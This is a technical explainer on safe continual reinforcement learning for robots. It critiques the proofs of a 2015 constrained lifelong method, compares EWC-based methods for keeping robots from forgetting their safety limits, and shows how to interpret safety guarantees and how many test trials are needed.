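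Anyone implementing the projection should also check the sign in its formula. The paper defines the distance between old and new parameters correctly, but the derived optimisation problem has a plus sign where that definition gives a minus.

### What the theorem proves about performance

The theorem concerns regret, which here means the learner's extra loss compared with the best fixed L and s that satisfy the limits. If θⱼ stands for all the numbers in L and s in round j, lⱼ is the loss in that round and u is any permitted alternative, then after R rounds

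Σ [ lⱼ(θⱼ) − lⱼ(u) ] ≤ O(√R)

The average extra loss per round therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√R. Bou Ammar and colleagues say that the regret of earlier lifelong methods grows in proportion to R, so the average loss of those methods need not approach the best possible. The new bound loosens with more tasks, more parameters or a weaker lower bound on the size of L.

The proof assumes that:

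- each action follows a normal distribution around the command that the parameters give, and actions and sensor features are bounded;
- each task's limits, together with a cap on how far inside them the parameters may lie, keep the parameters bounded;
- L stays within fixed bounds on its size;
- the designer knows the number of rounds in advance, because the learning rate depends on it;
- every task starts with s = 0, and this satisfies its limits;
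- the losses are linear.

The condition on L, as printed, requires every eigenvalue of LLᵀ to be above a positive number, which is impossible when there are fewer building blocks than parameters. For example, if L is the column vector (1, 2), the eigenvalues of LLᵀ are 5 and 0. The condition makes sense with LᵀL in place of LLᵀ, and LᵀL is 5 in this example.

**Linear losses.** The algorithm replaces each curved loss with a linear approximation at the current parameters. This is harmless for a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, because the approximation never exceeds the true loss, and a regret bound for the approximation therefore also holds for the true loss. But the loss here depends on the product Ls, so it is not convex when both L and s can change. For example, a single parameter with loss (Ls − 4)² has a loss of 9 at L = s = 1. The approximation made there predicts a loss of 45 at L = s =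 −2, where the true loss is 0.

Bou Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that a single linear approximation is too restrictive, so they make a new one every round. This keeps the approximation accurate near the present parameters. But regret measures the present parameters against the best permitted ones, which may be far away.

The set of permitted combinations is also non-convex, because the limits contain a product of L and s. In the earlier example, let l be the second entry of L, so that the limit is l × s ≤ 3. The choices l = 1, s = 3 and l = 3, s = 1 are both permitted, but their midpoint, l = 2, s = 2, gives 4 and breaks the limit. The projection onto such a set can send two almost identical proposals to points far apart, but the proof needs them to stay close together. The theorem is therefore convincing for a simplified problem with linear losses and a convex permitted set, but the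 paper does not show that it holds for the problem the algorithm solves.

In the proof, the loss is low when the policy gives a high probability to the actions in the recorded trajectories. Unlike PG-ELLA's formula, this loss does not weight each trajectory by its reward. Taken literally, low regret means that the policy reproduces the recorded actions, which is useful only if those actions were good. The experiments used eNAC, which learns from reward, so they are better evidence of performance than the theorem.

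### What the theorem leaves out about safety

The projection, not the regret bound, restricts how often the parameters break their limits. A successful projection brings every task seen so far within its limits, even if the robot performs badly. This helps protect against the kind of drift that made the wall policy unsafe. The regret bound does not limit the number of collisions either.

The protection on a new task depends on the starting policy. With s = 0, both of the wheeled robot's parameters are zero and, apart from random noise, it neither accelerates nor brakes. A robot already moving towards the wall will hit it. The wall rule correctly excludes this policy, since 0 − 0 is not at least 1. Here the theorem's starting condition conflicts with the limit that prevents the crash.

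If the all-zero policy satisfies every task's limits, it also guarantees that the projection has a solution, whatever L has become. If it violates any of them, as it does with the wall rule, there may be no solution.

The all-zero policy usually satisfies limits on the size of a command, but it violates limits that require a minimum amount of braking. The designer can sometimes avoid this conflict by expressing parameters as offsets from a known safe policy. For example, if α = (1, 3) + L s, then s = 0 gives a policy that brakes and satisfies the wall rule. But this changes the method, so the designer would have to adapt the projection and the proof.

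### What the experiments tested

Bou Ammar and colleagues simulated ten variants each of a spring-mass system, a cart-pole and a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors). The variants differed in physical properties, such as the drone's inertia, and needed noticeably different policies. In each round, the learner observed one task through 50 trajectories of 150 steps. Training lasted from 150 rounds for the spring-mass system to 10,000 for the quadrotor.

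The first set of experiments measured performance on tasks without safety limits. The new method started better and learned faster than both PG-ELLA and eNAC, even though eNAC received 50 extra trajectories per iteration on the spring-mass system and the cart-pole. These results support the method's way of sharing knowledge, but they don't show how much safety limits reduce performance.

The second set of experiments measured how many observations of a task each method needed before its parameters entered a "safe" region that the designers had chosen in advance. The new method needed one observation on each of the three systems. On the quadrotor, eNAC needed 545 and PG-ELLA needed 510. Bou Ammar and colleagues report that these two methods needed 95 and 100 observations on the spring-mass system, and 309 and 320 on the cart-pole.

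The gap is large but unsurprising, because the new method projects its parameters into the region. The other two methods have no information about the region, so their parameters enter it only if learning happens to move them there. The test confirms that the projection works, but it did not measure crashes or use a real robot.

One observation also involves a lot of driving. In the general set-up, it means 50 trajectories, or 7,500 steps, all before the first projection. The count of one suggests that the starting parameters were outside the region. A builder can avoid this by projecting the starting parameters before the first run, since setting the limits requires no data from the robot.

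The quadrotor experiment relied on a prior policy. It began with a *linear quadratic regulator*, a standard controller that engineers calculate from a model of the machine, rather than the all-zero policy that the theorem requires. An all-zero policy would have left the rotors without useful commands.

The largest gap in the evidence is that the plots showing parameters within their limits come from runs where the learner observed the same task in every round. They cannot show whether changing the shared L for a later task would push an earlier policy outside its limits or leave the projection without a solution. A better test would alternate between tasks with different limits and check every policy after each round.

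The amount of data is also far beyond what most real robots can collect. The quadrotor's 10,000 rounds add up to 75 million steps, or more than 17 days of continuous flight at 50 steps per second.

### Permitted parameters and safe states

The method keeps the policy parameters within limits, but protecting people and avoiding walls requires limits on the robot's movements. The designer must therefore choose A and b so that every permitted parameter vector produces safe movements. In the experiments, the safe regions were given.

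For the wheeled robot, the wall rule makes this connection, but only if the brakes can deliver the braking that the policy commands. Suppose the robot starts 2 m from the wall at 2 m/s with the permitted parameters (1, 2). The policy commands braking at 2 m/s². On the dry floor, the robot brakes as commanded and never touches the wall. On a slippery floor that allows only 1 m/s², it hits the wall at about 0.27 m/s, even though its parameters stay within their limits.

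A valid rule for the slippery floor needs a wider margin. If the robot's speed starts at no more than half its distance and never exceeds 2 m/s, the same calculation gives

α₂ ≥ 0.5 + 2α₁

The parameters (1, 2) fail this test. Each new floor may therefore need its own A and b, and the designer has to know about the change before the robot drives on the new floor. The projection enforces whatever limits it is given, even if they are out of date.

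Random exploration can also push commands past a limit. The parameters set only the average command, and the normally distributed noise around it can exceed the limit even when the average stays within it. Suppose the average braking command is 1.8 m/s², the limit is 2 m/s² and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². About 2.3% of commands will exceed the limit. Over 150 steps with independent noise, the chance that at least one command exceeds it is 97%. The designer can leave room for the noise, reduce it or cap commands at the limit.

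### When a designer can calculate the limits

Limits on motor commands are the easiest case. When a policy is linear in its parameters, as the wheeled robot's is, a command limit becomes a linear limit on the parameters for each possible sensor reading. For example, when the robot is standing still 2 m from the wall, its policy commands an acceleration of 2α₁. If the acceleration limit is 2 m/s², α₁ can be at most 1.

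If the command is also linear in the sensor readings, and each reading has a known range, the largest and smallest commands occur when each reading is at its minimum or maximum. The designer therefore only has to check those combinations. Six readings have 64 of them, which a computer can check easily. But the 2015 method allows only as many limits as there are parameters, so the designer might have to combine some limits or extend the method.

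Limits on position are harder because they depend on the whole sequence of actions. Even if the robot's dynamics are linear, only its state after one step depends linearly on α. The second action depends on the state the first one produced, so the next state contains products such as α₁α₂. After 150 steps, the formula for the state can contain products of 150 factors, and linear limits can rarely describe the exact set of safe parameters.

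The wall rule avoids this because it involves only states at the edge of a chosen safe region. The same approach works more generally if the designer has a control barrier function and a model in which each action has a linear effect. The barrier condition is then linear in the action, and the action is linear in α, so each state gives one linear limit on the parameters. The difficulty is covering every state at the edge with a manageable number of limits, though one was enough for the wheeled robot.

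Other research puts the limit directly on the state. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2024) studies a system with linear but unknown dynamics, whose position must stay in a safe region throughout the trajectory with high probability. The paper argues that nonlinear controllers suit such limits better than linear ones. A linear controller reacts in the same proportion everywhere, whereas a nonlinear one can react more strongly near the limit.

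They prove that regret can grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps T if the random disturbances cover a wide enough range, and with T^(2/3) for a broader class of disturbances. Enforcing safety can help the learner, because the corrections provide information about the dynamics without separate experiments. In a second paper, Schiffer and Janson (2025) give a safe algorithm with roughly square-root regret for a one-dimensional system. Regret is measured against the best *truncated* linear controller, which follows a linear rule but cuts off its output where necessary.

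These results are closer to what a robot builder needs because they concern where the system goes. But they cover a much simpler problem, with one system and no transfer between tasks, and they do not supply the missing connection for a drone or a walking robot.

### Why large neural networks are harder

Isele points out that linear policies are a poor fit for many robots with cameras and other rich sensors, and uses neural networks for harder problems. Limits on a network's weights are much harder to choose because the command is no longer linear in the parameters. Changing a weight in one layer changes the effect of weights in later layers.

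A tiny network shows why linear limits fail. Let its braking command be

c₁ × max(0, a₁v) + c₂ × max(0, a₂v)

One safe network has a₁ = 2, c₁ = 1 and zeros for the other two weights, so it brakes at 2v. A second has a₂ = 2, c₂ = 1 and zeros elsewhere, so it also brakes at 2v. The network halfway between them has a₁ = a₂ = 1 and c₁ = c₂ = 0.5, so it brakes at only v.

If linear limits permit two points, they also permit the point halfway between them. Linear limits that allow both safe networks therefore also allow the network halfway between them, which has half the braking. The designer could permit only one of the two safe networks, but this would exclude a policy that is just as safe. In a large network, the units of a layer can be reordered in an enormous number of ways, so the same problem occurs many times.

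The size of the 2015 method's table A is also a problem. The table has a row and a column for each parameter, so for a single layer of 65,536 weights it would contain about 4.3 billion numbers. Nobody knows what most of those numbers should be, even if a computer could store them.

Checking a finished network, as He and colleagues did for small sensor errors, is more feasible than describing all safe networks. But such a check can only accept or reject one set of weights, while a projection has to find the nearest acceptable set after each update.

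One compromise is to train the network in advance, freeze every layer except the last, and let the robot learn only that layer's weights. If the last layer outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, the command is again linear in the parameters the robot can change. The designer can then use the largest and smallest values the frozen layers can produce to turn motor limits into linear limits on those weights. Position limits still require a barrier function and a model of the dynamics. A designer who has both can run a safety filter instead, which also corrects commands that exploration noise has made unsafe.

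## Preventing a robot from forgetting its safety limits

The projection in the 2015 lifelong method doesn't work for large networks, because nobody can specify which weight values are safe. Most methods for preventing forgetting instead discourage changes to the weights that mattered in earlier tasks, which is easier but doesn't guarantee that the robot stays safe.

### How training erases caution

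Suppose a neural network drives the wheeled robot and has learned to brake in time at the end of the corridor. The robot then spends 500 episodes in an open hall, where the fastest policy hardly brakes. Each update changes the weights to increase the reward on the latest data. Those data contain no walls, so an update can weaken braking near walls without lowering the reward. When the robot returns to the corridor, it brakes too late, even though the wall, floor and brakes have not changed.

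In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) measured this effect in Frozen Lake, a small simulated grid with holes in the ice. They trained a policy on one layout, then on a second with the holes elsewhere, and tested it again on the first. The policy still chose a safe move in 88% of the squares where a wrong move could end in a hole. But only 10% of its runs were safe, because a single wrong move along the route can make the run unsafe. This happened even though the policy's input included a label for the layout, so it could have learned to treat the two differently.

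### The formal problem

Coursey and colleagues combine the condition against forgetting given earlier with a safety budget for every task so far. For a robot that is learning task τ, the full problem is:

choose π to maximise V_τ(s; π)

subject to V_k(s; π) ≥ V_k(s; π_k) − ε for every earlier task k

and C_k,j(s; π) ≤ d_k,j for every earlier task k and for τ

As before, π_k is the best policy for task k and ε is the tolerated loss of reward. The index j numbers the kinds of cost, each with its own budget d.

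The separate condition on cost is necessary because a robot can retain its performance without retaining its safety, as *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out. If the wheeled robot's collision rate in the corridor rises from 1% to 8%, it loses at most about 7% of its reward there. A 10% tolerance for lost reward would allow this, even though the collision rate exceeds a safety budget of 0.05.

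Sometimes no policy can meet all the conditions. If the robot cannot sense whether the floor is slippery, it has to brake early on dry floor too. If early braking reduces the reward by more than ε allows, the builder has to add a sensor or accept slower driving.

### Elastic weight consolidation

*Elastic weight consolidation*, or EWC, makes it costly to change weights that were important in an earlier task. At the end of task A, the algorithm stores each weight θ*_A,i with an estimate of its importance, F_i. During the next task, it minimises

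loss(θ) = loss_new(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

where λ sets the strength of the protection. The algorithm adds another such sum for each further task. It calculates importance from N recorded steps of the old task:

F_i ≈ (1/N) Σ ( ∂ log π(aₙ | sₙ) / ∂θ_i )²

A weight is important if a small change to it would strongly change the probabilities of the actions the robot took.

Suppose that one weight sets how hard the wheeled robot brakes near walls. Its value is 2 after the corridor task, and the loss in the open hall is ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1. If λF is 9, the combined loss is lowest at

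(1 + 9 × 2) / (1 + 9) = 1.9

and the robot keeps most of its braking. If λF is only 0.1, the weight drops to 1.09. A stronger reward can also override the protection, as Anisimov and colleagues warn. If the hall's loss is ten times as large, even the weight with λF = 9 drops to 1.47.

EWC can also underrate the weights that keep a robot safe. A careful robot rarely gets close to a wall, so weights that matter only there get a low importance. A weight that affects the action in 1% of the recorded steps gets a hundredth of the importance it would get if it had the same effect in every step. Coursey and colleagues calculated importance from the last episode of each task, which may contain no dangerous moments. A builder should add recorded or simulated steps from near the safety limits to this calculation.

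*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced EWC as a way to keep a network from forgetting earlier tasks, not as a safety method. The paper tested EWC on a series of Atari video games, where a program with ordinary training never learned to play more than one.

### Two versions that take cost into account

*Safe EWC* keeps the penalty on weight changes and subtracts cost from the reward:

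r′ = r − βc, with β = 5

In one benchmark, a simulated running robot earns a reward at each step roughly equal to its speed in metres per second, and a cost of 1 whenever it exceeds 3.21 m/s. Safe EWC subtracts β times the cost from the reward. With β at about 5, the robot gains more by breaking the limit than by running at it only above about 8.2 m/s. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) sets β by dividing the largest reward of a robot trained with ordinary EWC by its largest cost. Safe EWC has no safety budget, so the builder can limit harm only indirectly, by choosing β.

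*Cost-Fisher EWC* leaves the reward alone and changes the importance formula:

F_i ≈ (1/N) Σ ( 1 / (1 + cₙ) ) ( ∂ log π(aₙ | sₙ) / ∂θ_i )²

A step without cost counts fully, a step with a cost of 1 counts half, and a step with a cost of 9 counts a tenth. This protects the weights behind low-cost actions and lets training change the others more freely. But the training doesn't steer those other weights towards safer actions. When the cost is always 0 or 1, as it is for two of the three simulated robots, even an unsafe step keeps half its importance.

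According to the text, this version does not subtract cost from the reward, but the printed pseudocode still does.

### Three simulated benchmarks

Coursey and colleagues tested the two methods in three simulated settings:

- A two-legged "cheetah" runs as fast as it can under a speed limit. It loses its back or front leg, gets it back, and goes through eight such stages of a million steps each.
- A four-legged "ant" follows the same sequence, but loses two legs at a time.
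- A robot arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then does all three again. A coffee mug stands in the way, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees.

They compared the methods with PPO, which ignores safety, and with three algorithms that limit cost: CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID. They also tested PPO with ordinary EWC and with *experience replay*, which mixes old data into each update. They trained each method five times with different random seeds.

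Forgetting in the table is the reward a robot had lost when it returned to a task, divided by the reward it had gained by learning that task. For the arm, success rate replaces reward. Cost is the total during training, averaged over visits to a task.

| Method | Cheetah reward | Cheetah forgetting | Cheetah cost | Arm success | Arm forgetting | Arm cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,078.8 | 0.242 | 7,368.4 | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
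| CPO | 1,536.3 | 0.588 | 495.5 | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,553.5 | 0.284 | 830.6 | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,487.8 | 0.242 | 576.5 | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,036.6 | 0.242 | 6,422.6 | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Experience replay | 504.9 | 0.173 | 666.7 | out of memory | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631.3 | 0.180 | 393.1 | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067.1 | 0.221 | 6,293.5 | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

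On the cheetah, CPO had 93% less cost than PPO but more than twice the forgetting. Cost-Fisher EWC forgot slightly less than PPO but had nearly as much cost. CPPO-PID had low cost and forgot no more than PPO. Experience replay forgot least, but its cheetah barely learned to run, so it was too slow to break the speed limit.

Safe EWC had the lowest cost and the second-lowest forgetting. But its cost varied so much between runs and tasks that the standard deviation, 452.4, was larger than the average. Its lead over CPO on the cheetah could easily be due to chance. With the front leg missing, Safe EWC had about nine times CPO's cost. In 2025, Coursey and colleagues had found the opposite for the same damage, with a cost of 17.4 for Safe EWC and 629.7 for CPO. The studies used somewhat different algorithm settings, but such a reversal means neither ranking is reliable.

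The evidence from the ant is stronger. Safe EWC had a cost of 312.4 (standard deviation 65.5), compared with 886.4 for CPO, and their rewards were nearly the same. Most methods forgot little on the ant because they were still learning, and they often performed better when they returned to a task than when they had left it.

It is also unclear how much EWC contributes to Safe EWC. On the cheetah, adding EWC to PPO left average forgetting at 0.242, and no method in the comparison subtracted cost from the reward without also using EWC. When Coursey and colleagues instead added the cost to the training loss, the results matched those of PPO with EWC to the last digit. The researchers suggest that the cost term was too weak, but more likely it had no effect, because a recorded cost is a fixed number and gives the algorithm no direction in which to change the weights.

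### Why the arm failed its tasks

With Safe EWC, the arm succeeded in only 14% of attempts, compared with 89% for PPO. It pushed the button in 39% of attempts, closed the faucet in 3% and never closed the drawer. A mug lying on its side has a cost of 90, so Safe EWC subtracts 450 points at every step. With a penalty that large, an arm can score better by avoiding the mug than by completing its task. Even so, Safe EWC's cost on the button task was about ten times PPO's.

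PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID did even worse, possibly in part because of their cost budget. Coursey and colleagues set it at 25 because they considered a tilt of 25 degrees acceptable. But these algorithms limit the total cost over an episode of 500 steps, so a single step at a 25-degree tilt uses up the whole budget. CPPO-PID has the best forgetting figure in the table, but that figure is not very informative because its arm succeeded in only 1% of attempts and so had learned little that it could forget.

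These forgetting figures leave out cost, so evidence of forgotten safety has to come from the cost records. When the arm switched from the faucet to the button, CPO's cost jumped, although the rule about the mug had not changed. It jumped again when the arm later returned to the button. Safe EWC avoided these jumps, perhaps because an arm that rarely completes its task has fewer chances to hit the mug.

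The results also come only from simulated robots with soft safety limits, and the algorithm was always told when the task changed. A builder with that information could more simply save a copy of the policy after each task and load it when the task returns. EWC already stores the old weights. A saved copy doesn't change, so it can't forget the old task or benefit from later learning.

A robot may not need protection against forgetting if the changes are mild. Coursey and colleagues (2025) found that a single policy could learn to handle different masses and levels of friction, so they removed legs to make the tasks harder. A builder should first try training one policy on the full range of expected conditions.

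### Keeping the weights inside a safe box

A builder who needs a guarantee for the old task can replace EWC's penalty with a hard limit on the weights. SafeAdapt starts from a network that is safe on the old task and calculates how far each weight can move, in any combination, before the network might choose an unsafe action. The result is a box around the original weights:

θ_old − α ≤ θ ≤ θ_old + α

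After each training update, the algorithm moves any weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge. The algorithm needs only one region around a known safe network, so it doesn't have to describe every safe network.

In Frozen Lake, Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with ordinary training and EWC over ten runs. On the old layout, 100% of runs were safe with SafeAdapt, 60% with EWC and 10% with ordinary training. All three methods learned the new layout perfectly. On larger grids, SafeAdapt stayed safe on the old task but did somewhat worse on the new one.

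The proof requires a finite list of states and actions, with every unsafe action marked in advance. It also assumes that the robot always takes its policy's most likely action, so it does not cover exploration. The proof applies only to the old task, so the robot can still fall into holes while it learns the new one.

### Evidence from a real arm

*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested EWC and cost limits separately and together on a real KUKA robot arm. The arm first learned to reach four targets in varied simulations. It then practised on one target at a time, for 100 real episodes each, and incurred a cost if a joint reached its safety limit.

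When the training optimised only reward, the arm sped up, overshot the target and hit the joint limits, with or without EWC. With a cost limit but no EWC, its average cost stayed within the limit, but it adapted too closely to the current target and did worse on the others. The version with both kept average cost low and was the only one to improve on the original policy over all four targets, though it adapted more slowly.

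They then tried the combination on a grasping task with a limit on collisions. After 100 real practice episodes with the object in one position, the success rate rose from 20% to 60%, and the average cost fell to zero. This experiment is better evidence for combining EWC with a cost limit than the simulated benchmarks, because it shows what goes wrong when either part is missing. But real conditions have to stay within the range covered in simulation, and the system cannot detect when they leave it.

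### Re-testing old limits and logging cost per task

After each new task, the builder should test the robot on the old ones with learning switched off. Otherwise the robot may relearn during the test what it had forgotten, and the average result will hide its first mistakes. The most useful tests start near the edge of safety, such as 0.7 m from the wall at 1.5 m/s, because a policy that has forgotten how to brake may still look safe from an easy start.

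As with a prior policy, checking a budget of 0.05 takes about 60 collision-free runs per task. After the robot's tenth task, checking the nine earlier ones takes about 540 runs, so most runs have to take place in simulation. If the robot fails a check, the builder can restore the weights saved before the latest task.

The limits themselves also need checking. *Who Improves the Robot?* recommends reassessing old safety labels against the robot's current dynamics and sensors. A 10 cm warning zone that was wide enough with new brakes may be too narrow with worn ones, even if the policy has forgotten nothing.

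The builder should log costs separately for each task and, within each task, separate the first episodes after a change from the rest. Suppose the wheeled robot has ten collisions in its first 20 episodes on a new route and none in the next 480. Its average cost over all 500 episodes is 0.02, well within the budget, but its average over the first 20 is 0.5. To detect forgetting, the builder can compare the cost per episode when the robot left a task with the cost per episode when it returns, before any retraining.

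### Keeping the safeguard outside the network

If the safety filter or safety critic is separate from the policy network, retraining the policy can't erase it. In theory, this solves the problem for the limits the filter covers. With a perfect filter and unchanging dynamics, the theorem by Oh and colleagues holds even if the policy has forgotten everything about safety.

Some evidence also comes from hardware. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) let a real four-legged robot continue learning under the supervision of a separate controller based on a physics model. The system measures how close the robot is to the edge of a safe region, where a value of 1 is the edge. When the value reaches 0.65, the separate controller takes over for ten control steps and steers the robot back towards safety. The system also replaces the learner's unsafe actions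 in the training data with the controller's actions.

The robot trained for 20 episodes of 15 seconds each. It stayed within its limits on speed, height and turning in all five episodes for which Cao and colleagues show results, including the first. Without the safeguard, the same policy did not stay safe before or after 20 episodes of further learning. The results with the safeguard are encouraging, but five minutes of walking is too little to establish a low failure rate, and the robot did not learn a sequence of different tasks. The safety proof also requires a bound on the error in the physical model.

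A learned critic can itself forget if it trains mainly on recent data. As the policy gets safer, it produces fewer examples of danger, and the critic may become unable to recognise danger. *FAITH* (2026) describes a system that trains the critic and filter separately from the policy and keeps old examples of failures and near misses in their training data. Another option is to freeze a copy of the critic and let the robot act only when both the frozen and the updated critic rate the action as safe. This protects against forgetting but may make the robot too cautious.

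Anisimov and colleagues point out that a working filter can also hide forgetting. Suppose the filter corrected 2% of the wheeled robot's actions when the robot left the corridor, but corrects 15% when it returns. Even if the robot hits nothing, its policy has become less safe and would be dangerous without the filter. The builder should therefore log corrections for each task alongside cost.

Keeping the filter separate also doesn't help when its model is out of date. If the robot loses a leg, picks up a heavier load or drives onto a wet floor, the filter will remember the old limits perfectly and still apply the wrong ones. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, proposes adjusting the limits to present and predicted conditions. The system, LILAC+, also compares how fast conditions are likely to change with how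 fast it has managed to adapt before:

ρ = required speed of adaptation / achievable speed of adaptation

If ρ is above 1, the system tightens the limits before the change happens. In a simulated motorway-merging task, it had fewer violations than methods with fixed limits. But it read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the test does not show that a robot could detect a wet floor. The wheeled robot still needs a braking test in open space and an updated filter before it resumes learning near the wall.

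## Judging what a safety guarantee covers

Someone who has to approve a learning robot may hear only that it is "safe with 95% probability". To find out what that means, the approver can ask five questions:

1. What event does the guarantee bound? It could be a collision, an average cost or something inside the software.
2. With what probability does the guarantee hold?
3. Over what period: one step, one episode, one task or the robot's working life?
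4. Under which assumptions?
5. Is the software on the robot the version that the proof covers?

Suppose the wheeled robot learns with SOOPER, the method that falls back on a cautious prior policy. A collision costs 1 and ends the episode, the safety budget is 0.05, and the guarantee may fail with probability δ = 0.05. These two figures of 5% measure different things. If the guarantee holds, up to 5% of episodes may still end in a collision. If it fails, nothing limits the collision rate. Ignoring the discount, the chance of a collision in a given episode could therefore be as high as

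0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.098

or almost twice the figure that the approver heard.

The period a guarantee covers can also have gaps. Wendl and colleagues, who developed SOOPER, and Vignola and colleagues, who developed the sampled-model method, assume that someone resets the robot after each episode, and they leave learning without resets to future work. Their proofs therefore don't cover a delivery robot that works all day without a reset, or the drive back to the starting point. Both teams also average the cost over a stated range of starting positions, so their guarantees don't cover a robot that starts closer to the wall than that range allows.

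The table applies the five questions to the main methods.

| Method | Event bounded | Probability | Period | Main assumptions | Did the tested software match the proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Any failure | Certain | As long as the filter is on | Perfect filter, safe start, unchanging dynamics | No, the tested filters were imperfect |
| Recovery policy | Failures, measured but not proved | An estimate from logs | The logged episodes | Recovery works as often in new situations | No proof that recovery succeeds |
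| SOOPER | Expected cost above budget | At least 1 − δ | Every episode of one training run | Safe prior policy, valid error bars, known bound B, unchanging dynamics | No, it used neural networks and a hand-picked penalty |
| Sampled models (Sampling-Based Safe RL) | Expected cost above budget | At least 1 − 2δ | Every episode, plus the final policy | Safe first policy, known B, enough samples, unchanging dynamics | No, it used 30 samples or 5 neural networks |
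| SQRL | Discounted chance of failure above ε | Certain if the critic is exact | Learning on the new task | Exact critic, full coverage, no new danger from the dynamics | No, the critic was approximate |
| 2015 lifelong method | Policy parameters outside their limits | Certain if the projection succeeds | After each projection | The limits describe safe movements, and a solution exists | Only partly, since the drone started from a different policy |
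| Safe EWC | None | None | None | None stated | There is no proof |

Only the filter's guarantee rules out failures, and it holds only if the filter is perfect. The 2015 method's guarantee is also certain, but it concerns numbers in the software. An approver would need a separate argument that those numbers keep the robot away from people.

The last column is sometimes easy to improve. Fiedler and colleagues report that properly calculated error bars can be only slightly wider than the usual shortcut of two standard deviations, so a supplier who uses the shortcut cannot assume that the correct calculation would make the robot much too cautious. But the calculation still needs a valid B, the bound on how complicated the unknown function is.

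### Adding up risk over tasks

A guarantee for one task becomes weaker over a working life. If each of 20 tasks has an independent 5% chance of a broken guarantee, the chance that at least one breaks is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The approver should also check how many times δ appears in the theorem. The sampled-model method allows a probability of δ for wrong error bars and another δ for unlucky samples. With δ = 0.05, its guarantee may have a 10% chance of failing on each task, and about an 88% chance of failing at least once over 20 tasks.

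Tasks are rarely independent, because one wrong assumption about the brakes can affect all of them. The *union bound* avoids the problem. It states that the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances, however they are related. To keep the total over 20 tasks to 5%, the builder can therefore allow each task

0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

If nobody knows how many tasks the robot will learn, the builder can give task number k a share of 0.05 / (k(k + 1)). The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many tasks the robot learns. The first task gets 2.5%, and the twentieth gets only about 0.012%.

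Reducing δ from 5% to 0.25% widens the error bars in the earlier formula only a little, by at most about 0.9 standard deviations. But the guarantee holds only if the formula's assumptions do. If B is wrong, the true chance of failure may be far above 0.25%, whatever δ the builder enters.

Even an unbroken guarantee allows harm to add up. A robot that learns 20 tasks in 500 episodes each, with a budget of 0.05, may have

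20 × 500 × 0.05 = 500 collisions on average

without breaking any guarantee. The approver should therefore ask for the total number of permitted collisions as well as the probability.

### How many trials are enough

Tests can check a failure rate without relying on a proof. If a robot fails in a share p of trials, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1%, the tester needs

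0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 299

So it takes about 300 trials without a failure. With one failure, the same conclusion takes about 470 trials in total, and with two failures it takes about 630. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The tester has to choose the number of trials and the number of failures allowed before starting. A robot with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If its builder responds to each failed test with a change that has no effect on the failure rate and then retests, the chance of at least one pass in 14 tests is about 51%. The approver should therefore ask to see the failed tests too.

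For guarantees about training, one trial is a complete training run. Checking δ = 0.05 would take 59 successful runs, compared with SOOPER's five on the race car. Checking δ = 0.0025 would take about 1,200. Nobody is likely to do that many on a real robot, so confidence in such a small δ has to come from the proof and from tests of its assumptions.

### Why an update makes old trials less useful

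Suppose the wheeled robot passes 300 trials on Monday and updates its policy overnight. Monday's trials tested a different policy. If the new policy chooses the same action as the old one with probability 99.9% at every step, the chance of at least one different action in a 200-step episode is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

Without further information, the new failure rate could be up to 18 percentage points higher, because a single different action near the wall may cause a crash. The possible increase stays within 0.1 percentage points only if the two policies differ in no more than about five steps per million, and most updates change far more steps than that.

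If the robot updates its policy after every episode, 300 clean episodes include just one trial of each policy. They provide evidence about the average safety of the series but little about the latest policy. To address this, builders can collect data under a fixed policy, train a new version offline and test that version before release.

The other option is to test a safeguard that stays fixed while the policy changes. To test a safety filter, the tester can replace the learner with a program that always requests full acceleration towards a foam wall. If the filter prevents a collision in 300 trials from a suitable range of starting states, the result remains useful after policy updates. It no longer holds if learning changes the filter, or if a later policy takes the robot into states outside the tested range.

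### Testing the assumptions

**Calibration of the error bars.** The builder holds whole episodes out of training and compares each predicted next state in them with the measured one. Holding out single steps instead would make the test too easy, because neighbouring steps in an episode are nearly identical. The error bars must include measurement noise as well as the model's uncertainty. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 46 of 1,000 measurements should fall more than two standard deviations from the prediction. If 120 do, the bars are too narrow.

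The builder can widen the error bars until they contain the right share of outcomes, then check them on new episodes. Wendl and colleagues mention such corrections as a way to get reliable error bars in practice. The builder should check fast approaches to the wall separately, since thousands of easy steps in open space can hide bad predictions there. Even a good result supports only part of the assumption, because the proofs require the true dynamics to stay within the error bars for every state and action at once, which a test can disprove but never confirm.

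**Coverage of states.** The builder can divide the robot's speed and distance from the wall into ranges and count the test data in each combination. Twenty ranges for each give 400 combinations, and adding three kinds of floor and two loads raises the number to 2,400. Some combinations are impossible or harmless, but the robot has no evidence about an empty one near the edge of safety, so it should hand control to its prior policy before entering it. This check works only for conditions that someone records. If the log omits floor type, data from dry floors can make a combination look covered even if the robot was never tested on a wet floor.

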